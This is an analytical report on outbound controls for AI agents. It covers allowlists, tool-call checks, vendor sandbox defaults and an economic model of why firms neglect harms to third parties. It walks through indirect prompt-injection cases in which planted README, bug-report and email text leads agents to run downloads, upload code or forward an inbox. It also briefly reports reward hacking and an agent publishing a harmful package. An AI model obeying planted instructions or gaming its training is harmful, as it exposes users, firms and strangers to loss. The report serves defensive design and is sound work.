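# Outbound controls on AI agents: whom they protect and why firms adopt them

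## What outbound controls are, and why a firm may skip those that protect others

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it act, for example by browsing websites, running code, sending email or making payments. Many of the systems it reaches belong to other people. An outbound control is any limit on what an agent may reach or do outside its own environment. Engineers also call it an egress control when it limits network traffic. Outbound controls range from strict ones, such as a firewall that blocks every connection not on a short list, to a sentence in the agent's instructions.

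Deploying firms, meaning those that put agents to work whether or not they built the model, apply outbound controls unevenly. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave their agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that only some agent software had even basic network filtering.

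A firm may skip outbound controls partly because they cost money and agents are new. Another reason is that when an agent goes wrong, the harm often falls on a third party, meaning someone other than the agent's user, the firm deploying it or its supplier. A firm that does not pay for a third party's losses has little financial reason to pay for preventing them.

### How an agent acts, and where a limit can go

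*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent's loop as repeatedly planning, acting and observing the outcome. The language model only produces output such as text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as "send email" with an address and a message. The surrounding software, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the result (a delivery notice, an error, the text of a web page) to the model's input. The model then proposes the next step. The loop runs until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or declines to continue.

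Much of agent security depends on how a firm checks the actions a model proposes before they are carried out. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, argues that operators should treat the model as an untrusted source of code and validate its output before anything runs. The survey gives the example of a coding assistant whose user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has planted an instruction in one project's README file for any AI to download and run a program. The harness feeds the README to the model, the model proposes the download, and the harness executes the tool call if nothing checks it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

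A firm can limit an agent's actions at several points. It can write the limit into the model's instructions, before the model proposes anything. It can check each tool call before the harness runs it, either with an automatic rule or by asking a person. It can filter the traffic that leaves the machine, whatever tool call produced it. Or it can label that traffic, so that the receiving system's operators know an agent sent it and can apply their own limits.

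| Control | How it works | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Text in the model's input forbids or discourages an action; nothing outside the model enforces it | Whomever the firm had in mind when writing it, usually itself and its users |
| Network allowlist | Software permits connections to listed destinations and refuses all others | The deploying firm, against loss of data; third parties only at unlisted destinations |
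| Tool-call rule | Software outside the model checks the tool, its arguments or the recipient before the call runs | The firm and its users if the rule guards data or money; third parties if it restricts whom the agent may contact |
| Rate limit | Software counts actions and stops the agent above a set number per hour or day | Third parties, if it caps messages or requests; the firm, if it caps spending |
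| Approval step | A person must confirm the action before it runs | The user and the firm; third parties only as far as the person considers them |
| Identifying the agent | The agent's software adds a marker to its requests that shows an agent is acting, and ideally for whom | Third parties, who can refuse the agent or trace it afterwards |

A prompt instruction is the cheapest of these controls and the least reliable. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and a model that does so may also ignore the firm's own instruction.

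A network allowlist applies regardless of what the model proposes. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in locked-down environments where all outgoing traffic had to pass through a proxy, an intermediary program that refused every domain outside a fixed list of 205. A firewall rule rejected any traffic that bypassed the proxy, including traffic from other programs the agent had started. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy that also inspects the contents of encrypted connections, so it can apply rules to the page address and the HTTP method as well as the site. The method generally indicates whether a request fetches or submits something, so a firm could let an agent read a website but not post to it, which a list of allowed sites cannot do.

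All this assumes that the control is running. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs agents in isolated environments during training. It reports a test of six environments labelled "egress-denied". All six reached the internet, because only one patched version of the underlying system installed the guard that the label implied.

Identification does not block anything by itself. Reid and colleagues point to Web Bot Auth, a marker that an agent's software can attach to web requests even when the receiving site does not require it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues for disclosure because recipients who know that an agent is acting can judge properly whether to accept the transaction.

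### Data leaving the firm and harm arriving elsewhere

Much of the engineering literature on agents treats outbound control as a way of keeping data in. An agent that reads confidential records and can also reach the internet may, after a prompt injection, send the records to an attacker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the server platform Kubernetes, recommends network policy as the most direct way to stop this. The policy blocks all traffic except to a short list of destinations, typically little more than the address of the language model. When a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it, and a person has to approve it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about agents in healthcare, gives each kind of agent its own list of allowed destinations. Agents for research and development may reach the model provider Anthropic,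 the code-hosting site GitHub and the task tracker Linear, so no instruction can make them send records to an arbitrary mail server.

An agent can harm outsiders even when no data leaves the firm. It can overload a small website with requests, send a stranger a hundred unwanted messages or order goods that nobody wanted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a mistaken order affects the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the item matters for safety, the risk to workers. None of these people agreed to let the agent place orders. The text adds that an agent, unlike a clerk, may place forty orders before anyone looks. In *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that use people's online accounts for them, the costs to platforms and third parties come from privacy leaks, fraud, system load and security holes.

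An allowlist that a firm designed to prevent data theft may do nothing to prevent these harms, because agents can cause them through permitted destinations. The healthcare agents with access to GitHub cannot send patient records to an unknown server, but they can still post a hostile comment on a stranger's software project if their credentials allow it.

Some controls that protect a firm also protect outsiders. Keeping a hospital's records inside protects the patients whose records might leak as well as the hospital, and a blocked connection cannot carry an attack. Beyond that, what an allowlist does for outsiders depends on what its designers wanted from it, and two AI developers give different reasons in accounts of their training systems. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) explains the Chinese developer DeepSeek's allowlists as a measure against reward hacking, in which a model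 under training earns its score in a way nobody intended, such as by finding the answers somewhere it should not look. That is a problem for DeepSeek alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites both reward hacking and harm to external systems, whether from the agents' behaviour or from the number of their requests. Its developer sends many package downloads to internal copies, which reduces the load on outside servers, though the report presents this as a way to depend on them less, and some traffic still reaches them.

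Security surveys also tend to focus on self-protection. Dehghantanha's survey lists the assets at stake as the data the agent can see, the credentials it holds, the machines it runs on and the integrity of its behaviour. These are mostly the deploying firm's and its users' assets, although the survey does include fraud against others among an attacker's possible goals. *AI Agents and the Law* observes that work on value alignment, which tries to train models to behave in line with human values, has likewise concentrated on the provider and the user and paid little attention to third parties.

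### When a firm buys a control

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. A University of Maryland report, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), applied the idea to computer security. A firm that spends too little on security bears only its private costs: finding and repairing the breach, losing customers and meeting any legal liability. If malware spreads from its network to a business partner, the firm does not bear the full cost of the partner's lost sales.

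A simple inequality shows how this affects the purchase of an outbound control. Let c be the yearly cost of the control, and d the amount by which it cuts the yearly probability of an incident. Let F be the loss that an incident causes the firm itself and T the loss it causes third parties. Finally, let s be the borne share, the fraction of T that the firm expects to pay. A firm that cares only about expected money buys the control when

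c < d(F + sT)

Society as a whole, which counts everyone's losses in full, gains from the control when

c < d(F + T)

If s equals 1, the two conditions are the same. If s is lower, the firm will refuse a range of controls that are worth their cost.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a control costs $40,000 a year and lowers the yearly probability of an incident from 5% to 1%. An incident would cost the firm $500,000 and third parties $2 million. If the firm expects to pay nothing towards the third parties' loss, the control saves it an expected 0.04 × $500,000 = $20,000 a year. The firm declines the control because it costs twice that. Yet the control would save the firm and third parties together an expected 0.04 × $2.5 million = $100,000 a year. At any price between $20,000 and $100,000 a year, the firm would decline a control that saves more in total than it costs.

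Rearranging the firm's condition shows that it adopts the control only if s, the share of the harm to others that it bears, exceeds (c/d − F)/T. In the example c/d is $1 million, so the threshold is ($1 million − $500,000)/$2 million, or 0.25. If the incident would do the firm no direct harm, F is zero and the threshold rises to 0.5. A cap on how many strangers an agent may email in a day is probably close to this case, because sending too many emails may do the firm almost no direct harm.

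If the control cost only $15,000, the firm would buy it for its own protection even at s = 0, and third parties would benefit for free. If it cost more than $100,000, it would not be worth buying even after counting the benefit to third parties, so a firm's refusal to buy a control does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

The formula simplifies by using a single d, as if the control cut the probability of data theft and of harm to outsiders equally. The healthcare allowlist may sharply cut the chance of a data leak while barely changing the chance of a hostile comment on GitHub. In such cases a firm, or its critics, would have to do the calculation separately for each kind of incident. The value of d also changes as the firm adds controls. *Delegation Rights* represents the cost to outsiders as K = ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁i), where i is investment on the agent's side, ρ₀ is the cost with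 no investment and ρ₁ is the effectiveness of the investment. With ρ₁ set to 1, the first unit of investment halves the cost to outsiders, and it takes two more units to halve it again. On that assumption, outsiders gain most from the first controls that a careless firm adopts.

Choi finds the same gap with a fuller model, in which the firm also chooses how widely to deploy AI. Total damage from a breach is (1 + e) times the firm's own loss, where e is outsiders' loss as a multiple of the firm's. In Choi's illustration for financial services, where e is 1, the firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84 on the model's scale, against 4 without risk. A regulator who could limit deployment but not dictate security spending would choose 0.26. The equations also imply that the firm spends about 0.58 on defence for each unit of deployment, whereas a planner who controlled both and counted everybody's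 losses would spend about 1.24. Choi chose these parameters for illustration rather than measuring them, so only the direction of the differences is informative. The model adds to the simple inequality by showing that a firm can respond to risk by using AI less, and may look cautious for doing so, while still deploying more and defending less than outsiders would want.

### What the borne share consists of

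A firm bears a third party's loss only if someone notices the harm and recognises that an agent caused it, someone traces the agent to the firm that deployed it, and the firm then pays through a court order or a settlement. The borne share is the product of the probabilities of detection, attribution and recovery, each conditional on the previous step succeeding, assuming that any recovery covers the full loss.

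Suppose the chances are 0.5 for detection, 0.6 for attribution and 0.8 for recovery, which are also invented figures. Their product, s, is 0.24, just under the example's threshold of 0.25. The control would save the firm $39,200 a year, $800 less than its $40,000 cost, so the firm declines it. Because the chances multiply, a low value for one limits the effect of raising the others. A law that guaranteed full recovery would raise s to 0.30, enough to change the decision. But if attribution succeeded only one time in ten, the same law would leave s at 0.05.

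Agents make attribution unusually difficult. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a record that links each decision to the resulting action as a precondition for any liability rule, because a firm cannot be made to pay for a harm that nobody can trace. Reid and colleagues write that "without identity, attribution collapses," because a log entry is useful only if an investigator can reliably tie it to the agent that produced it, and an agent without a fixed identity can appear as a different agent next time. They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

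*How to Count AIs* (2026) calls identification that ties an agent to the humans behind it "thin identity", and argues that it would let the law hold those humans accountable. According to the paper, this would probably solve only a small part of the problem, since people may take due care in building and instructing an agent that then does something they could not predict. For the borne share, the concern is recovery, because where liability depends on fault, a careful firm may owe nothing even after the victim has found it. Whichever legal routes raise s in practice, they all require attribution first.

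This gives the firm a reason not to identify its own agent, since doing so raises its expected cost. Suppose that in the example a free marker on every request raises the chance of attribution from 0.6 to 0.9. The borne share rises from 0.24 to 0.36, which makes the $40,000 control worth buying for the firm. With the control, the yearly probability of an incident falls from 5% to 1%, and the total yearly cost to everyone, including the price of the control, falls from $125,000 to $65,000. But the firm's own expected cost rises from $49,000 to $52,200. A firm that considered only its own expected cost would leave the marker off, even though this costs everyone else far more than the firm saves.

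### What the inequality leaves out

Reputation is the most obvious omission. Suppose that news of harm to a stranger would cost the firm another $500,000 in lost sales, but only if the news comes out and names the firm. With the earlier chances of detection and attribution, that happens 30% of the time, which adds $150,000 to the expected value of F. The threshold for s then drops from 0.25 to 0.175, so a firm with a borne share of 0.24 now buys the control. Some evidence suggests that firms do think this way. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that those with public-facing agents kept them tightly scoped. The researchers connect this with reputational risk, though some of the companies also had regulators to satisfy.

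Customers can have a similar effect by refusing to sign a contract until a control is in place. They would likely ask first about the safety of their own data, so they probably push firms more toward controls against data exfiltration than toward controls that protect third parties.

*Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, which uses the financial industry as its case study, argues that private firms would not devote so much money and staff to security unless it brought them an adequate private return. This is a fair objection to any claim that firms neglect security in general, but it has less force against the narrower claim that they neglect harm to third parties. Heavy spending shows that F is large for many incidents, and a bank can spend generously on those while ignoring the incidents for which F is small.

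The inequality also assumes that the firm knows d, but in practice d is a guess. The Maryland report notes that nobody can observe a breach that a control prevented, so managers can compare what happened only with their own earlier prediction. The report argues that this makes security harder to sell to senior management than other ways of saving money, and that firms therefore tend to underinvest until a major breach occurs. Internal accounting habits also seem to matter. The survey in *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* found that treating cybersecurity as an important part of the controls behind a firm's financial reports has a significant positive effect on investment, which c, d, F, T and s would not predict.

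Lost usefulness also belongs in c but is easy to forget. Some effects of a control are easy to measure. In *Sandman*, guards on inbound and outbound traffic together raised the median time to create an environment from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. Controls can also take staff time. *Caging the Agents* mentions updating lists when services change their network addresses and making exceptions when developers need an agent to reach somewhere new. The largest part of c may be the value of work that the agent can no longer do. Reid and colleagues describe a direct trade-off, since an agent with a narrower scope is easier to control but less able to solve problems. If the $40,000 in the example covered only software and staff, and the control also prevented $70,000 worth of useful work, its true cost would be $110,000 and society would be better off without it. A firm can test for this before enforcing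 a policy. The proxy in *Avalon-M1*, for example, has an audit mode that records what a policy would have refused without refusing anything.

Finally, a firm may have a control by default, before it works out whether the control is worth buying. A supplier that builds a control once and ships it switched on to thousands of firms spreads the cost of building it, and each firm then has to make an effort to remove the control rather than to get it. In the example, the firm would keep the control at any price below $20,000, even if it never expected to pay a third party anything.

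## Network allowlists in coding and cloud agent platforms

A coding agent runs commands on a machine that may hold source code and passwords, and it reads text written by strangers, such as the README files and bug reports of public projects. Several suppliers now build network allowlists into the platforms that run these agents, so customers no longer have to assemble their own from separate firewalls and proxies. GitLab, which hosts software projects, does this for its Duo agents, and Microsoft is testing a similar control in its cloud service Foundry. NVIDIA publishes OpenShell, software that puts an agent in a sandbox, an environment with enforced limits. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends sending agents' traffic through the same firewalls as other cloud programs' traffic.

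### How a platform refuses a connection

On GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, an agent can work inside an automated job on a machine called a runner. The job starts from an image, a package containing an operating system and tools. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the job first checks the image for Sandbox Runtime, a program from Anthropic. If it finds the program, the job writes a settings file listing the permitted domains and restricted files, then tests whether a sandbox will start. Inside the sandbox, the agent can write only to its working directory and a temporary folder, and it cannot read the SSH keys that it might use to log in to other machines.

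Suppose an instruction planted in a bug report leads the agent to try to upload the firm's source code to an unfamiliar website. Sandbox Runtime intercepts the request and compares the domain with its allowlist. By default, the list contains only the customer's GitLab site, the GitLab service that handles the agent's workflow, and two names for the local machine. The website is not on the list, so the upload fails.

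Microsoft's control applies to "hosted agents", which customers write themselves and run on Foundry. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes an agent that checks invoices and needs only two addresses, one for vendors and one for payment records. A document might contain an unknown upload link, or a new software library might follow an unexpected URL. A check inside the agent's code would catch only the calls that pass through that code, and the library's calls might not. The customer therefore writes a separate policy that permits listed hostnames and refuses everything else, and attaches it to the agent's definition. Audit mode lets the customer see what the agent tries to reach, while Enforced mode blocks whatever the rules do not allow.

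A separate permission keeps open the connections that Foundry itself needs, so the refusal covers the customer's application but not every connection from the machine. Microsoft describes the control as a preview that is not intended for production use. As of September 2026, the control is therefore better evidence of what Microsoft plans to sell than of what restrains agents in actual use.

OpenShell checks more about each connection, including which program makes it and which method the request uses. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, the user starts a sandbox with no network policy and tries to fetch a line of text from GitHub with a common program called curl. The proxy blocks the attempt, and the log records the destination, the program and the reason. The user then adds a policy that lets curl read from GitHub's programming interface but not write to it,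 and the same fetch succeeds. When the user tries to create an issue, a public report on someone's project, the proxy allows the connection but blocks the request because it uses the POST method.

### Domain, program and path

Matching by domain is coarse because many customers can share one domain. GitLab offers an optional list of more than a hundred recommended destinations, including GitHub, the main package registries and every address that ends in s3.amazonaws.com. Amazon's storage service gives its customers' storage areas, called buckets, addresses of that form, so a rule that permits the firm's own bucket in this way also permits an attacker's. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* describes this route, in which a compromised program copies data to a bucket in another account, and recommends a policy that refuses any bucket outside the customer's organisation. GitLab warns that data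 could leave through its recommended destinations and keeps the list off by default.

Data can also leave before any connection opens. To find a website, a computer sends the site's name to a directory service, the domain name system (DNS), and an attacker can hide data in that name. On AWS these lookups normally bypass the network firewall, so AWS sells a separate filter for them and suggests that customers enable it first.

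OpenShell also checks which program opens a connection. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy identifies the executable file through the operating system and examines the programs that launched it. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of the file at first use and refuses the connection if someone replaces the file during the session. In one sample policy from NVIDIA, two GitHub tools may reach GitHub and two Python installers may reach PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, while the agent's own program may reach neither. A downloaded malicious script therefore cannot connect to GitHub directly, but the agent can still run an approved GitHub tool, which can write as well as read unless another rule restricts it to reading.

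That requires a rule on the method and path of each request, so OpenShell decrypts the traffic with a certificate it creates for each sandbox. Simple rules of this kind do not work for some services. In GraphQL, a format for requests, the body of the request determines whether it is a harmless query or a destructive change, and NVIDIA provides another kind of rule for it. AWS also offers, in preview, a proxy that filters by path and method.

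Users can easily leave these finer rules unenforced. Unless the user specifies a protocol for a destination, OpenShell checks only the host, port and program, then relays whatever follows. Once the user specifies one, the default for violations is "audit", in which the proxy logs the request and forwards it anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode and switching to enforcement after checking the rules. If a user forgets to switch, the proxy will record the agent's unwanted posts without blocking them. The record could help a stranger trace the harm, but the deploying firm holds it and has little reason to share it unasked.

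### A list with two services on it

Suppose a firm's allowlist lets its coding agent reach only GitHub, where the firm keeps its code, and npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The list matches domains, and the agent has credentials for the firm's accounts on both services.

| What the agent attempts | Result under the domain list | Who mainly loses if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a password to an unknown server | Blocked | The firm |
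| Scans strangers' machines for weaknesses | Blocked | Third parties |
| Copies the firm's source code into a public GitHub project | Permitted | The firm |
| Files fifty unwanted pull requests on strangers' projects | Permitted | The projects' maintainers |
| Publishes a harmful package on npm | Permitted | People who install it |
| Downloads the same package ten thousand times | Permitted | The registry |

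An allowlist protects outsiders most when an agent scans for weaknesses, because the agent may try thousands of machines, none of them on the list. The firm probably did not have those machines in mind when it wrote the list, but blocking every unlisted destination protects their owners too.

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to read it before accepting or rejecting it. Fifty bad pull requests can waste days of a maintainer's time, and maintainers may face worse, as in the matplotlib dispute of 2026. A domain allowlist does not prevent this because the agent uses GitHub for its ordinary work. The list also does not limit how many downloads an agent makes from an allowed domain.

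Whether an allowlist can stop an agent from publishing packages while still letting it download them depends on whether the registry uses separate addresses for the two. npm, the JavaScript registry, uses the same address for both, and GitLab's recommended list includes it. PyPI, the main Python registry, takes uploads at a separate address, which GitLab's list omits. The recommended list therefore gives GitLab customers a barrier against an agent publishing a harmful package on PyPI, which a Claude model did in 2026, but no equivalent barrier for npm.

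Keeping the credentials away from the agent does not solve the problem either. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a service in which software outside the sandbox adds the secret token to each request to GitHub, so the agent never sees the token and cannot leak it. But the agent's requests still carry the firm's authority, and GitHub will still accept the fifty pull requests if the token allows them.

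The firm could close part of this gap with the kind of rules OpenShell supports, letting the agent read any public project but write only to paths under the firm's own name. This would stop the unwanted pull requests. It would also stop the agent from copying source code into an attacker's project, so the firm might adopt the rule to protect itself. But the agent could no longer send useful fixes to other people's projects without a person's help. The firm has less reason to cap downloads, because a cap mainly benefits the registry and does little to protect the firm's secrets.

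InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at the boundaries of its sandboxes and along permitted network paths. Anthropic writes that containment is where its engineers have put the most effort and where many of the most surprising security failures have occurred.

### Whose losses the suppliers mention

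Suppliers are fairly open about the purpose of these products, and the following examples all concern losses to the customer. GitLab says its sandbox protects against "unauthorized network access and data exfiltration" and helps to keep out malicious code and prevent unauthorised data gathering. Microsoft recommends the stricter of two outbound modes for Foundry's managed networks to customers who want to "minimize data exfiltration risk". NVIDIA describes each permitted destination as a path by which data could escape. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic's article introducing sandboxing for its coding agent Claude Code, mentions the danger that the agent deletes files its user wanted to keep.

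In March 2026, the container company Docker's default policy for its agent sandboxes was designed around the customer's safety alone. It blocked connections to private network addresses, the user's own machine and the cloud service that can hand out credentials, but allowed the rest of the internet. This kept an agent from probing the internal systems of the firm that deployed it, but left it free to probe other organizations' systems on the public internet. The policy also did little to prevent theft of the firm's own data, since an agent could send data to any public address. By May, Docker's *Policies* described three presets instead: one without restrictions, one that permits common development services, and one that blocks everything until the user makes exceptions.

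An outbound control can benefit people other than those the vendor says it protects. NVIDIA's marketing page *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* recommends blocking write requests because they could carry data out. In NVIDIA's own tutorial, the same rule stops the user from posting a pointless issue titled "oops" on a public project, which benefits the project's maintainer. AWS's firewall can cut off an intruder's channel for sending commands to a compromised machine. AWS presents this as protection for the machine's owner, but it also makes the machine less useful for attacking other people.

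However, some requests harm only outsiders. None of the purposes above would lead a supplier to consider how many pull requests an agent should send to a volunteer in a day.

### What a customer gets without changing anything

Defaults differ greatly, sometimes within one company. Microsoft's *Set up private networking for Foundry Agent Service* describes a setup with no public outbound access by default. Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product for keeping cloud systems running, starts in "unrestricted" mode, which allows all outbound traffic. Customers must set up the new policies for hosted agents themselves. These policies sit in the same kind of policy file as Microsoft's content filters, and according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, an agent runs without a content filter if its definition leaves out the policy setting.

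OpenShell blocks all traffic unless a policy permits it, but many users will start with some permissions already in place. According to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?*, the standard image includes permissions for Claude Code and for common tasks such as installing packages and running git, which developers use to share code. Cloudflare's sandboxes, by contrast, block unlisted hosts only once the developer supplies a list.

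| Product | Outbound access at the start | Who can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo, standard image | Four destinations | Group owners or administrators, and project maintainers if the administrators let them |
| Foundry hosted agents | No customer rules until the customer attaches a policy | Anyone with permission to change the account's policies |
| Azure SRE Agent | All destinations | Already open; the agent's administrator can restrict it |
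| OpenShell, standard image | Destinations for Claude Code, package installation and git | The operator, in the policy file or by approving a refused request |
| Cloudflare sandboxes | All destinations until the developer sets a list | The developer, even while the sandbox is running |

GitLab gives administrators the most explicit choice about who may widen the allowlist. In flexible mode, a project's maintainers can add domains in a configuration file, and GitLab merges them with the administrator's list. In strict mode, GitLab ignores the domains they add but still applies any extra blocks. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* justifies flexible mode by the need to reach outside services that a project depends on. This mode lets the people who benefit from a wider list widen it themselves, but GitLab reads the file only from the project's main branch, so a firm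 can require a colleague to review any change.

OpenShell lets an operator approve new destinations while the agent works. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted destination, the proxy blocks it and shows the request to the operator. An approved destination stays in the policy until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, so NVIDIA advises operators to review each request. An operator trying to unblock one task may not consider what else the agent could do at that destination later.

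### When the sandbox cannot start

GitLab's sandbox works only if the image contains Sandbox Runtime, the agent runs on a runner, and the job has the privileges to create an isolated environment. If the image lacks Sandbox Runtime or the job lacks the privileges, GitLab by default runs the agent without the sandbox. The job's log contains a warning, but the network rules do not apply, and the agent can reach any address its runner can. GitLab points out that a job can finish normally without this protection.

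GitLab says it lets jobs run where sandboxing is unavailable so that work can continue. It has an incentive to do this, because a customer notices a failed job at once and may complain. A job that runs without protection usually causes no problems, and when it does, some of them may affect people who are not GitLab's customers.

Version 19.6 added an option that makes such jobs fail. A group owner or administrator must select it, and it then applies to every project below, with no way for a project to switch it off. However, the job checks only that a program with the right name is present, so a project that supplies its own image or set-up script can substitute a different program. GitLab also says the set-up script runs before the sandbox starts and has access to the tokens of the user who triggered the job, so anyone who can change the script can affect what runs with that user's credentials.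 For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab suggests a second barrier, such as a firewall on the host machine.

Claude Code appears to behave in a similar way. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's products, describes a setting that treats an unavailable sandbox as a hard failure and says it is meant for firms that require sandboxing. NVIDIA chose differently for one version of NemoClaw, a package built around OpenShell. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* says that sandboxes for a coding agent called Deep Agents will not start if the system cannot enforce strict limits on files. That rule covers files, not the network, but it shows that a supplier can make refusal the default.

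The training environments described earlier, which were labeled "egress-denied" but reached the internet, had much the same weakness. In both cases, a customer or colleague who reads the configuration sees a restriction, but only a test from inside the environment can show whether it exists. GitLab has published instructions for such a test, in which the agent's job prints evidence of what it can reach.

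### How widely firms use the lists

Documentation shows which controls firms can turn on, but not whether they have done so. AWS writes that customers often leave outbound traffic open because they fear breaking their applications and because the risk feels less immediate than an attack from outside. AWS sees many customers, but it also sells the firewalls, and it doesn't say how many customers leave this traffic open.

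Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which most organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary. This is at best suggestive about network controls, because the survey concerned privileges and access-control frameworks. A firm can do badly on both and still run its agents behind a tight network filter, or do well on both with a loose filter.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use. One field covers sandboxing, including whether the agent runs in a virtual machine, on the user's own computer or somewhere else. Another covers guardrails, including those that a firm building on the product can add. A virtual machine with an open internet connection would count as a form of containment under the sandboxing field, but it would not protect a stranger whose website the agent overloads. Other fields cover conduct towards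 outsiders more directly by recording whether an agent identifies itself to people and to websites, and whether it obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's operator asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages.

An index of products cannot show how customers configure them. A developer may accurately disclose a sandbox that few customers enable, or one that many customers enable and then open to a hundred domains. A survey of only whether firms have a network allowlist would have the same problem. It would record the same control for a GitLab customer with four permitted destinations, an OpenShell user whose finer rules are still in audit mode, and a firm whose jobs silently run without the sandbox. It would be more useful to measure the share of agent runs under an enforced allowlist, and the share of those runs in which the agent could write to other people's projects.

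### Why firms turn the lists on, and what they cost

The most obvious reason to adopt these controls is to protect secrets, and suppliers advertise them for that purpose. Another reason is compliance. GitLab supplies a hardened image for customers with obligations such as FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. The image runs the agent without administrator privileges and needs no internet connection while the agent works. Customers' demands for certification can also lead firms to adopt such controls.

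Convenience is the motive particular to agents. Without a sandbox, a cautious coding agent has to ask its user before it runs each command. Anthropic says this tires users, slows work and limits what the agent can do by itself. In a later article, it reports telemetry showing that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and observes that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. With a sandbox, the agent can work freely inside fixed limits and needs to ask only before crossing them. Anthropic says this reduced prompts by 84% in internal testing.

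The 84% figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it measures interruptions rather than harm. Still, a simple calculation shows why a firm might find the sandbox attractive. Users who approve 93% of prompts refuse about seven in every 100. If a sandbox removes 84 of those prompts, all of which users would have approved, 16 remain and users refuse seven of them. Users are much more likely to read prompts properly when nearly half deserve refusal than when one in fourteen does. The calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate its size, because the two percentages come from different measurements and it is generous to assume that users would have approved every removed prompt.

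The effect on outsiders is less clear. Before, a command that posts to an outside service may have required the user's approval, and a considerate user might have refused. Now the agent may post without asking if the service is on the allowlist and the command runs inside the sandbox. Users approved so often that the loss may be small, but the firm saves time while outsiders receive any extra unwanted posts. A firm can avoid this by still requiring approval for messages and publications sent to allowed services.

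A firm has to weigh these benefits against the tasks that an allowlist breaks and the work of maintaining it. Older firewalls filter by IP address, and services such as GitHub, PyPI and npm use large ranges of addresses that change often. Microsoft warns that keeping such lists current takes a lot of work and that an outdated list breaks the agent. It offers a bypass that lets the agent reach these services through Microsoft's own connection until the customer's network team updates the list, and asks customers to treat the bypass as temporary. Filtering by domain name removes much of this work, though someone still has to find out which domains a package installer needs, and a single download may require several.

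NVIDIA suggests starting with a minimal allowlist and using the log of refused requests to find what is missing. Cloudflare shows how to let a sandbox reach GitHub and npm while it installs packages, then cut off all web access. That works for an agent that needs the internet only at the beginning. An agent that consults outside services throughout its work needs a longer list for more of the task, and AWS acknowledges that this makes allowlists harder to design for agents than for ordinary programs.

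People who maintain an allowlist are more likely to hear that it is too short than that it is too long. If it omits a destination the agent needs, a colleague's task fails and the colleague tells them the same day. But when the agent causes trouble at a permitted destination, the complaint has to come from a stranger who may not know which firm to contact. Over time, this should make the lists longer than outsiders would like, even at firms that protect their own data well.

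## Rules on individual tool calls: Progent and an email agent

A network allowlist that lets an agent reach a mail server does not distinguish a reply to a customer from an advertisement to a stranger. To tell them apart, software has to examine which tool the model proposes to use and with what recipient, text, attachment or amount. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, and the National University of Singapore that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a written policy before the call runs. The language model takes no part in the check, so a planted instruction may change what the model proposes without changing what the current policy allows.

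### How Progent checks a call

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, which are the details the model fills in. A condition can compare an argument with a fixed value, look it up in a list, measure a list's length or match text against a pattern. When the model proposes a call, Progent first checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool and blocks the call if one matches. Otherwise, it runs the call only if a rule that allows it matches.

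After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message to the model. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason for the block and tells the model to try other tools or arguments and finish the task.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to post a summary of the user's recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the policy expands to let the agent read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the agent has the name, the policy narrows again so that messages can go only to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The model follows it and tries to send the email, but no rule allows the tool for sending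 email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to Slack.

A language model writes this changing policy. It drafts the first version from the user's request and proposes updates as results come in. Those results may contain attacks, so Progent checks each update with a solver, a program that settles logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

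A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

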